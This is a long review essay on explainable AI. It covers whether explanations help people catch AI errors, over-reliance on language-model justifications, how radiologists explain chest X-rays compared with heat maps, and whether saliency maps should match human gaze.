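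Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants learned to discount the AI.

The wildfire image fits that account well. Its answer was also wrong, most people could judge the case for themselves, and the explanation helped. The ease of the case could therefore explain the result, even if causal stories have no special power. Each participant in Bansal's experiment saw 20 or 50 items, so its results are also much less likely to depend on one unusual argument.

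### Explanations that let people check the answer

Two members of Bansal's team later proposed a general reason for such results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

In their example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. A faulty route doesn't prove that the maze has no good one. But checking a route takes so much less effort than finding one that a person working with an AI could do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

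Most explanations of AI decisions offer no such check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks sound even though the label is wrong. An AI can also give the right answer for a bad reason. A reader who notices this may reject the answer, and one who doesn't reject it still has to work out the answer from scratch.

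To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in those five the people and the AI together outperformed either alone. In three more, including both kinds of task in Bansal's experiment, the combination also outperformed either alone, with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

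The law questions show how much depends on that decision. Each has one correct answer, which a careful reader can confirm, so in principle they are as checkable as a maze. Fok and Weld nevertheless class the explanations as not allowing verification. They are probably right, because a good argument for one option does not tell the reader whether there is a better argument for another. They discuss a similar problem, finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A route to one exit does not show whether another is nearer, and they predict that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest route to each. Bansal and colleagues had tried something like this by explaining the AI's two most likely answers, which for the reviews meant both possible answers. This did not significantly improve accuracy, so seeing both sides is evidently not enough when the reader still has to weigh them.

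The satellite experiment doesn't fit the theory easily. A contrast such as "The structure is no longer there" should be the easiest explanation to verify, since both images are on the screen, yet contrasts had no significant effect. The result is consistent with the theory if verifying an observation is different from verifying a verdict. Someone can confirm that a roof has changed without knowing whether the damage is minor or major.

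Causal stories are harder to check, because a photograph of a damaged roof can't confirm that a hurricane hit it. Their apparent success fits better with an exception that Fok and Weld allow, where an explanation has a flaw so obvious that it reveals the error.

The scenario with the right level and the wrong place is an example of being right for a bad reason, but people did not respond quite as Fok and Weld describe. No strategy appeared to make them reject the correct level more than another did. Some people accepted the bad reason along with the correct level and moved their pins to an undamaged spot. For a relief agency, a misplaced pin could matter as much as a wrong label, since a crew needs to know which building to go to.

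Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. A person may reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be a good way to check the answer. This is a reasonable defence of using people's explanations as a machine's, provided that the explanations can be checked. They accept that over many decisions a faithful explanation may help people learn what the AI is good at, which an explanation written by somebody else can't do.

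### Experiments since 2025

Recent experiments with language models mostly support the idea that people do better with material they can check than with an argument. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked whether each fact was correct. They had made 30% of the facts wrong. One group could consult the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and another a justification written by a language model.

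| Participants could consult | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% |
| Written justification | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With the justification, people accepted 86.5% of answers and judged 80.8% correctly. Both figures include the correct answers they accepted, so the gap of 5.7 points is the difference between the wrong answers they accepted and the wrong answers they rejected. Since 30% of all answers were wrong, people accepted about 18% of the total in error, or roughly 60% of the wrong answers.

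Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08), because people with the justification also accepted nearly all of the correct answers. Reporting only overall accuracy would therefore have hidden the problem. The justification also made people faster, taking them 25 seconds per judgement, compared with 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to written explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes produced objections anyway. Participants who thought the check was independent had good reason to rely on it, and a model told to look for errors might have helped them more.

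*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion without that complication. Participants answered questions with the help of a language model, and explanations made them more likely to submit the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, a lower share than without the explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that over-reliance was lower when the model cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies. The effect of inconsistencies makes it more plausible that a visibly bad argument produced the satellite result.

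A fluent explanation can discourage people from checking the evidence that would reveal any flaws in it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. Participants said these documents were their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used them less when the AI also supplied a written explanation, and went back to them mainly when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

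In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Mathematics should be a favourable case for explanations, since a reader can go through a solution line by line. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The students were few and already good at the task, so this shows only that the working gave them no large benefit.

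Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges, which let them compare many more explanations. Their score averages the judge's accuracy over four equally weighted groups: right and wrong answers, each split by whether the judge had assessed the answer correctly without its justification. A judge that believes everything scores 0.5, however accurate the tested model is. The most accurate models tended to give the least helpful justifications, and the drop was mostly in those for wrong answers. When judges had initially accepted wrong arithmetic answers from one small model, they caught 72% of these errors after reading the justifications. After the model was further trained on which responses people prefer, they caught 60%.

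Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, but adding outside information did, whether it was a comparison of the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem or an external fact-check. If the causal explanation of the wildfire worked because a beginner had argued badly, it may help less when a capable model writes it, since readers would have fewer bad arguments to notice.

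## How radiologists explain a chest X-ray to colleagues

Radiologists train for years, and other doctors regularly ask them for a second opinion, so they have much more practice at explaining what they see than the crowdworkers who explained satellite images after about 13 minutes of training. In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) recorded 13 radiologists explaining X-rays. In a short follow-up, *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (2023), they argue, apparently from the same recordings, that AI systems should explain X-rays in a similar way.

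Seven of the participants were attending radiologists, who are fully qualified, and six were residents, who are still training in the specialty. In 90-minute video sessions, each participant talked through about 12 chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. The researchers told them that every patient had symptoms such as cough, fever and shortness of breath. For each image, they also specified an imaginary listener, who was an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student. No listener was present, because the researchers wanted explanations they could compare with those of AI systems that don't hold conversations.

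### From a blob to a follow-up scan

Kaufman and Kirsh divided the transcripts into seven kinds of content. The radiologist typically begins by pointing to a region of the image, then names a finding (a description of what is visible, in the vocabulary of the field) and infers an impression (a conclusion about disease). The clinical context follows, sometimes with a suggested next step. Hedges, alternatives and advice on how to read an X-ray can appear at any point.

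The researchers illustrate this with a simplified example that begins "This blob might be a ground glass opacity by the hazy shape". The table breaks the example into parts, using wording from both papers, and compares it with a Grad-CAM heat map from CheXpert, a system that classifies chest X-rays. The heat map is of a different patient and is labeled "Pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), with a probability of 0.824.

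| Content | Radiologist's words | Heat map with label |
|---|---|---|
| Region | "This blob" | Coloured area |
| Finding | "a ground glass opacity" | Missing |
| Help with the finding | "by the hazy shape" | Missing |
| Impression | "an infection like COVID" | "Pulmonary edema" |
| Help with the impression | "given the pandemic" | Missing |
| Next step | "a follow-up CT" | Missing |
| Hedge | "might be" | One probability for the label |
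| Alternative | "If it's an artifact" | Missing |
| Help with the process | "I would check their lung apices" | Missing |

The heat map links a location to a disease without naming the feature that is supposed to indicate fluid. The single probability is also less informative than the radiologist's hedges, which can distinguish doubt about whether the blob is real from doubt about what it means.

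### Why the order might matter

Kaufman and Kirsh argue that the order matters because each step gives the listener grounds for accepting the next. In the example, the listener has to find the blob before she can check that it is hazy, and the haziness is the reason for calling it a ground-glass opacity. That term suggests a limited set of causes, including infection, chronic interstitial disease and acute damage to the air sacs. The pandemic then makes one infection, COVID-19, more likely than the rest. If the listener thinks the blob is an artifact, she can object at the first step and need not consider COVID-19.

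A heat map doesn't show the order in which to look at the image. If it highlights several areas, a novice might start with any of them and not see how they are related.

This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers counted how much of each kind of content the explanations contained, but didn't test whether rearranging the explanations made them harder for listeners to understand. The participants also didn't always work in this order. One described starting with a hypothesis based on the patient's clinical context and then searching the image for evidence. The sequence may therefore be a good way to present a diagnosis even if the radiologist reached it differently.

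Both papers describe explanations, but neither tests whether imitating them would help anyone read an X-ray. The sessions had no listeners, so the researchers could not check whether the radiologists' explanations worked.

### Colleagues and students

The imaginary listener made a large difference to what the participants said. These are averages per explanation:

| | Attending radiologist | Resident | Medical student |
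|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Terms for findings | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Help with findings | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Terms for impressions | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Help with the process | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Students heard about one and a half times as many terms for findings as attending radiologists did, but received about eight times as much help in recognising those findings. They also received far more general guidance on how to read an X-ray. A system that adapted to its audience only by adding or removing findings would therefore miss most of the difference. Residents and attending radiologists heard fairly similar explanations, and most of the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

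The researchers told participants to tailor each explanation to its listener, which may have exaggerated the contrast, but a heat map is still the same for everyone.

### Explaining the system and justifying its answer

The words "given the pandemic" refer to something that isn't in the X-ray. A radiologist can take the pandemic into account, but a network that receives only the image cannot. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanation from justification. An explanation describes how the system processed the image, such as which region it used. A justification supports the result with outside information, such as the patient's earlier X-rays, another type of scan or the prevalence of the disease.

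Xie and colleagues surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order imaging and act on the results. All but one of the referring physicians said they would probably trust a human radiologist, but only a third trusted the idea of an AI radiologist. They expected to want an explanation mainly when they disagreed with the AI or were unsure whether they or the AI was right.

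After designing a prototype with three doctors, Xie and colleagues concluded that radiologists want more explanation, including marks on the image, while referring physicians care less about the processing and want more justification. This is plausible, since a radiologist can judge the marked region herself and a referring physician often can't. The doctors who knew more radiology tended to work from the image to the diagnosis, while those who knew less tended to start with the diagnosis and work back to the image. This difference could be a problem for a fixed order of steps, but three doctors are too few to establish it.

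Three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students then tried a fuller version of the prototype. They found comparisons with other X-rays the most helpful feature. None of them was a radiologist, so the evaluation provides little evidence about what radiologists want.

Before using the prototype, five of the six participants could not say how the AI had reached its result. Afterwards, all six said that it had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones. Xie and colleagues count this as better understanding because it reflects that the AI had learned from data. But the network took a single X-ray as input, so it did not use the patient's earlier images. The researchers noticed this misconception in two participants and recommended showing clearly what the AI had and had not used.

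Radiologists freely mix explanation and justification, and a listener has little reason to separate them when both come from the same person. A machine that did the same could easily give a false impression of how it works. For example, "The patient's last X-ray was clear" might be true and useful, but if the network never received that X-ray as input, the statement should come with a note saying so.

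### How well heat maps find disease

Pointing to the region is the first step in Kaufman and Kirsh's sequence, and heat maps should be best at this step. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition to provide the correct answers, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well people could do.

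Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hottest point fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point chosen by the second group of radiologists. For lung lesions, it did so 65.9% less often. Grad-CAM did worst on conditions that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. It did better on large areas of abnormal lung, and for two conditions its highlighted area overlapped the correct outline more than the radiologists' did.

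The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, far more reliably than its heat maps located them. The network would score an X-ray with a device higher than one without about 97% of the time, but the hottest point on the heat map was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to know whether the network or the heat map caused these misses.

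Saporta's study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented it as a warning about heat maps, but researchers still use them. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area of abnormality. However, the researchers chose only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and a partial match is a much easier standard than the one in Saporta's study.

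Newer models can give the location as the coordinates of a box. *RadSight* (2026) gives an example of locating a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. RadSight's box has an 83% overlap with the correct one, and a box from another model, Hulu-Med, has 6%, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Researchers naturally pick examples that make their model look good, but a box this close to the right one would be a good substitute for "this blob".

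The box isn't necessarily a better explanation. The question had already named the disease, so the model only had to locate it. The model may use different evidence when it makes a diagnosis.

### What happens when doctors use the explanations

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit from heat maps. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays and saw either the AI's score alone or the score with a heat map.

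In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each person assessed 80 cases: 20 with only the AI's diagnosis, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's diagnosis was right in 70% of cases. The model that wrote the explanations had learned from sentences in real radiology reports, which link a diagnosis to visible evidence and often mention its location, severity or certainty. The experiment is therefore a fairly close test of whether imitating radiologists' explanations helps.

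Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding the heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. This partly supports Kaufman and Kirsh, since the combination provides both a region and a reason. But the software produced the map and the sentence separately, so the doctors had to work out how the two were related.

Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. Correct explanations helped people when the AI's diagnosis was right, but misled them into agreeing when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs, and its highly rated explanations drew people towards that answer. A doctor who confirms that the region and the finding are right may be more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

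In a randomised experiment in 2022, 220 American physicians, most of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw boxes around the important regions. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with the boxes and 85.3% accurate with the comparison image. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the boxes and 26.1% with the comparison image, a difference that was not statistically significant.

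The comparison image resembles the feature that Xie's participants liked best, but it was less effective than the boxes in this experiment. The physicians didn't find advice with either type of explanation significantly more useful, so asking them how useful it was would not have revealed the difference in effectiveness. They also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the AI was right. Because every physician saw one type of explanation or the other, the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation. It also can't show how well software would draw the boxes or choose the comparison images, because radiologists did both.

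Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, though on CT and MRI scans instead of X-rays. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with a short written description. One group worked alone. The others got help from the language model GPT-4, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those working alone (by 12.2 percentage points), those given the bare diagnosis (by 7.2 points) and those given the list (by 9.7 points).

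Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time and the step-by-step answer 30.4% of the time. But they followed a diagnosis given alone 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning made almost no difference to how often they rejected a wrong diagnosis.

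Some of the advantage over the bare diagnosis came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant at the 5% level when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills (p = .081), or when they kept only the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. The last check left out many of the cases where the advice could have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

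These experiments suggest that showing doctors a region of the image is useful, particularly when a reason is given too. They provide much less evidence that explanations help doctors reject a wrong diagnosis.

### Reports tied to regions

Software can now reproduce much more of the radiologists' sequence than a heat map shows. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a system that first surveys the whole X-ray, then selects one anatomical region at a time and interprets what is there before moving to the next. It writes the report last, so a doctor can trace a statement in the report back to an interpretation and a region.

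Huang and colleagues found that the system was more consistent when it inspected regions of the X-ray than when it reasoned only in text. They scored how well the findings in its reasoning matched those in its final report, with 1 being a perfect match. Inspecting regions raised the score from 0.728 to 0.894.

However, adding reasoning improved the reports only after further training. A version trained to write reports without reasoning scored 0.335 on GREEN, a measure that weighs correct findings against clinically important errors. Text reasoning reduced the score to 0.314, and inspecting regions raised it only to 0.320. Further training that rewarded the system for choosing the right regions and getting the clinical content right raised it to 0.360.

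Such scores also don't reliably show whether a system has used the image. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes a baseline that gives every patient the same report, the most common one in the data. On one dataset, it scored 0.649 on GREEN, higher than the 0.614 of an earlier region-based system called RGRG. On another, RGRG scored higher, at 0.272 to the baseline's 0.188. The baseline probably did well on the first dataset because many of the X-rays were normal, and a standard report is usually right for those.

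The reasoning these systems learn from is mostly reconstructed. Huang and colleagues had a language model turn finished reports into 159,416 step-by-step examples, using templates based on how radiologists work. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for teaching a model to locate evidence. In that method, the language model that wrote the examples received the correct answer along with the X-ray, and was told that the reasoning "should read like a radiologist's internal monologue". A system trained this way learns from reasoning written with the answer already known, and sounding like a radiologist is no evidence that it uses that reasoning to reach an answer on a new X-ray.

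The sequence is also still incomplete. A system needs information about the patient to recommend a sensible next step, and one trained on reports written for doctors is unlikely to learn to give the extra help that students need.

Huang and colleagues tested whether ARIVE's reasoning helps people check a report. Reviewers identified more of the faulty reports when they could see it, but they took longer. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, so a fairer comparison would give reviewers without the reasoning the same amount of time.

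## Where people look when they classify a picture and when they explain it

A radiologist's explanation usually begins with a region of the image, but it may not be the region she looked at when she recognised the disease. Researchers often score saliency maps by how closely they match human gaze, so they have to decide whether to track people's eyes while they classify an image or while they explain the classification. In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked eye movements during both tasks.

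The researchers showed 62 people from a university in Hong Kong 160 photographs of everyday things, such as ants, lemons, sofas and umbrellas. In the first task, participants named each picture aloud as soon as they recognised it. In the second, they saw the same pictures with the correct labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted. The researchers told them to imagine explaining to someone who didn't know the categories, such as a very young child, and gave an example for an elephant that began "a long trunk below the eye".

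### Sorting people by their gaze

When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to another. The researchers summarised each person's stops on each picture with a hidden Markov model, which here consists of a few oval regions where the stops cluster and the probability of moving from each region to each of the others. Software then sorted the participants into two groups, so that people in the same group had similar regions and movements across all the pictures.

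One group had large regions and ranged widely over the picture, a pattern the researchers call explorative. The other group had small regions and kept to part of the object, which they call focused. The researchers had set the number of groups to two, so the study doesn't show that there are exactly two kinds of people. They also placed each person on a scale between the two patterns:

EF = (E − F) / (|E| + |F|)

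E and F are log-likelihoods, which measure how well the typical explorative and focused patterns fit the person's gaze. A higher number means a better fit. If E were −100 and F were −120, the score would be 20/220, or about 0.09, which is slightly explorative. A negative score would mean the focused pattern fitted better.

### What changed between naming and explaining

People's gaze ranged much more widely when they explained a picture than when they named it, by about one and a half standard deviations on this scale. Qi and colleagues suggest that people need only enough evidence to decide when they name a picture, but look for everything relevant when they explain it. In the naming task, focused participants were slightly faster than explorative ones (945 milliseconds versus 1,015) and about as accurate.

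The difference may also be due to time, since participants took about a second to name a picture but could keep looking at it while they typed an explanation. A pilot study by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, suggests that purpose matters too. Twenty people looked freely at the same pictures for five seconds each, and explained them in a later session. Their gaze was more focused when they explained, although they probably looked for longer. So explaining seems to widen gaze compared with quick naming but narrow it compared with looking freely.

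A person's pattern when classifying did not predict their pattern when explaining. The correlation was .16 and not significant, though with 61 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. A researcher therefore can't rely on recordings of people classifying to learn where the same people look when they explain.

### Teaching a child and giving an adult a clue

When they explained, 47 participants were explorative and 15 were focused. The researchers assessed their explanations in two ways. Two computer-vision experts rated how well each one would teach a person who didn't know the category, and 124 other people tried to guess the label from the text without seeing the picture. These results are adjusted for the explainers' English, since only seven of them were native speakers:

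| | Explorative explainers | Focused explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for teaching, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Labels guessed correctly | 53% | 63% |

Explorative explainers used more words that people associate with sight, such as "black and white stripes", while focused explainers used more nouns close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for "sofa". An adult who reads "chair" has a good chance of guessing "sofa", but a child who has never seen a sofa learns little from it about what one looks like.

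The teaching result is weaker than the result from the guesses, because no child or other learner took part. The researchers had also told the experts to judge how well an explanation would teach through the visual features of the image, which favoured visual words. The guesses are a more direct test of an explanation, but only for people who already know the categories.

An earlier analysis of the same explanations, *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), found that the kind of object also mattered. People looked more widely and used more visual words for natural things, such as lemons, than for manufactured ones, such as brooms, for which they used more nouns close in meaning to the label. A heat map can point to visual features but can't show that a sofa is a kind of chair, so it may leave out more of what people would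 say about a sofa than about a lemon.

### Comparing gaze with saliency maps

Qi and colleagues then compared people's gaze with saliency maps for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They turned the gaze recordings into heat maps by blurring the spots where people's eyes had rested. One of their two measures of similarity was the cosine between a gaze map X and a saliency map Y:

cos = (X · Y) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

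The top of the fraction multiplies the maps point by point and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their overall strength. The measure is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

The saliency maps were more like people's gaze during explanation than during classification, and most like the gaze of explorative explainers. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, came closer to human gaze than Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients. The closest was a version of RISE that corrects for some pixels being masked more often than others. Qi and colleagues connect this with people's preference for causes they can observe, since RISE changes the picture and records what happens to the output.

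A control reported in a footnote weakens that interpretation. The researchers compared the gaze of explorative explainers with a plain outline of the object, drawn by people and containing no information about the network. The outline matched gaze better than Grad-CAM did, and about as well as ordinary RISE, so a map that only marks where the object is can score about as well as RISE. Corrected RISE beat the outline, so the object's position doesn't explain all of corrected RISE's similarity to gaze. Some of the rest may come from smoothness, because a blurred gaze map fades towards its edges and an outline doesn't.

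Looking at more of the picture can also raise the score. Suppose a saliency map highlights a zebra's head, flank and legs equally but not the grass. Someone who looks only at the head gets a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the map, while someone who looks equally at all four regions, including the grass, gets 0.87. People look at more of the picture when they explain, which may be part of the reason saliency maps resemble where people look when explaining more than where they look when classifying.

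### Can anyone recognise the picture from the highlighted part?

A more practical test is to hide everything except the part that a person or a method has selected. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, did this with 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out all but 5% of each picture and chose the visible part in four ways. One was based on where an earlier group of 25 people had looked while classifying the pictures, and another on the area the same people had outlined as most relevant. The other two used Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the picture into segments and ranks them by their influence on the network.

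In the stricter of two experiments, 24 new participants saw a label and then a fragment, and decided whether the two matched. Mismatched labels named the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network that the two methods were used to explain, and checked whether the right category was among its top five out of 365.

| How the visible 5% was chosen | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor scenes | People's errors: landscapes | Network right: objects |
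|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

People did best overall with the parts that other people had chosen, but neither saliency method was consistently worse than the other. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top, but in dining rooms it tended to show the dishes on the table, which identify the room. XRAI was better at picking out objects, but in offices it often chose a computer screen, which looks like a plain dark square when everything around it is black. A study of only lighthouses and a study of only offices would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which method people can read more easily. A further 32 sets of ratings, from people who had already done one of the experiments,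 showed much the same pattern.

More surprisingly, the network recognised objects from people's drawings far more often than from the regions that Grad-CAM or XRAI had identified as important to it. The two methods may have missed the regions most useful for recognition. But the network was trained on whole photographs, and a neatly outlined lighthouse on a black background may simply be easier for it to recognise than a patch of lighthouse and coast. There were also only 20 pictures of objects, so each one changes the result by five percentage points. With this little of the picture visible, the network recognised no indoor scenes, whichever method had chosen the part.

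People recognised objects about equally well from gaze fragments and from drawn ones, but the network was right 35% of the time with gaze fragments and 80% with drawn ones. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs in the gaze fragments lowered its accuracy, although the two kinds of fragment showed similar content. A saliency method's score against "human attention" could therefore depend on whether researchers tracked people's eyes or gave them a drawing tool.

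### Training saliency maps to match human gaze

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) went further in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, using human gaze to design the maps. Their method, HAG-XAI, combines the network's feature maps and their gradients, as Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM combines them by a fixed rule, while HAG-XAI has eight adjustable numbers that are trained to make its maps match human gaze as closely as possible.

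Four of the numbers control how much weight positive and negative values get. For a value θ in a gradient or feature map, the method calculates:

φ(θ) = a⁺ · max(θ, 0) + a⁻ · min(θ, 0)

Setting a⁺ = 1 and a⁻ = 0 discards negative values. Setting a⁺ = 1 and a⁻ = −1 makes a negative value count as much as a positive one of the same size. The other four numbers set the strength and width of two blurs. Because HAG-XAI has so few settings, and they only reweight and blur signals from the network, it can't simply learn to outline every object. This is an advantage over training a second network to predict where people look.

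Liu and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting or inserting the highlighted pixels. For two image classifiers, HAG-XAI made the maps more like human gaze but slightly less faithful in most cases. For two object detectors, which locate and name each object, it made the maps more human-like and generally more faithful. With the settings learned from driving scenes, HAG-XAI also had the best faithfulness scores of the five methods tested on a separate set of everyday photographs.

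With the detectors, even raw human gaze was usually more faithful than the existing saliency maps, although the people looking for vehicles knew nothing about the networks. This is probably because a detector has to find the edges of a car, so it can't rely on the road as much as a classifier can, and people looking for cars also focus on the cars. The existing maps for these detectors were scattered and noisy.

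Most of the improvement came from blurring. These are the results for one of the detectors, YOLO-v5s, where a higher insertion score means that adding the highlighted pixels restored more of the network's confidence:

| Version of the method | Correlation with gaze | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| No learned adjustments | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Learned blur only | 0.668 | 0.081 |
| Full method | 0.691 | 0.084 |

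Blurring alone provided more than nine-tenths of the gain on both measures. For the other detector, Faster R-CNN, the insertion score was slightly higher with blurring alone than with the full method. Human gaze may be a convenient guide to how much to blur, but researchers could also adjust the blur to maximise faithfulness directly. The results don't show that the maps needed more detailed knowledge of how people look at cars.

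HAG-XAI is trained only to match human gaze, and its maps for the classifiers lost some faithfulness to the network's decisions, although a later survey, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), describes the method as matching human attention while remaining faithful. The 2024 journal version by Liu and colleagues adds that HAG-XAI increased users' trust for both kinds of network, so people trusted the classifiers' maps more even though those maps described the network less accurately.

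### Is similarity to human attention a fair score?

Yang and colleagues used the gaze recordings from the explanation task as a benchmark for saliency maps. They also trained a model to predict where people would look, to avoid tracking people's eyes for every new picture. Among three saliency methods, RISE matched the model's predictions best.

They used only the explorative explainers, because the experts had rated their explanations higher for teaching. If they had chosen explainers by how often other people guessed the label, they would have picked the focused group. RISE beat Grad-CAM with either group in Qi's data, so using the focused group might not have changed that ranking, but it would have changed what counts as a good map. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a similar point about language models' explanations of their own answers. Scoring an explanation by its similarity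 to a human one ignores that several explanations may be valid.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They accept that plausible explanations can help people understand and trust a decision. But they argue that using plausibility as a goal produces misleading explanations and prevents people and AI from doing better together than either does alone.

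The problem is clearest when the network is wrong. Suppose it mistakes a lighthouse for a windmill because the lighthouse stands in a grassy field. A faithful map highlights the grass, which looks odd and might make the user check the answer. A map that highlights the tower gets a better score because it is closer to where people look, but it hides the mistake. A person can only improve on the AI by noticing when it is wrong, and the map that would help them do so gets the lower score.

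*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. If researchers replaced the network with one that recognised lighthouses entirely by the sea, the human benchmark for each picture would stay the same. A low score also needn't mean the map or the network is at fault. Müller and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about which areas matter. They cite an earlier experiment in which people ranked pieces of a scene by relevance and put the main object first. Other people then needed fewer pieces to recognise the scene when a saliency method had chosen the order than when people had, apparently because the method included more of the surroundings.

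Even so, there is a case for measuring plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it among the properties an explanation should have, arguing that it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. Ease of interpretation is the better reason, because a perfectly faithful map is of little use if nobody can understand it, whereas ease of acceptance helps only when the AI is right. Müller and colleagues add that automated tests of faithfulness are often unreliable, and that maps people can't understand can make them distrust an accurate network.

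The best reply to Jin and colleagues is therefore that similarity to human attention should be a second test, used only to choose between maps that are about equally faithful. Under that rule, a map that highlights the tower could not rank above one that correctly highlights the grass. Liu's results with object detectors show that faithfulness and similarity to human attention don't always conflict.

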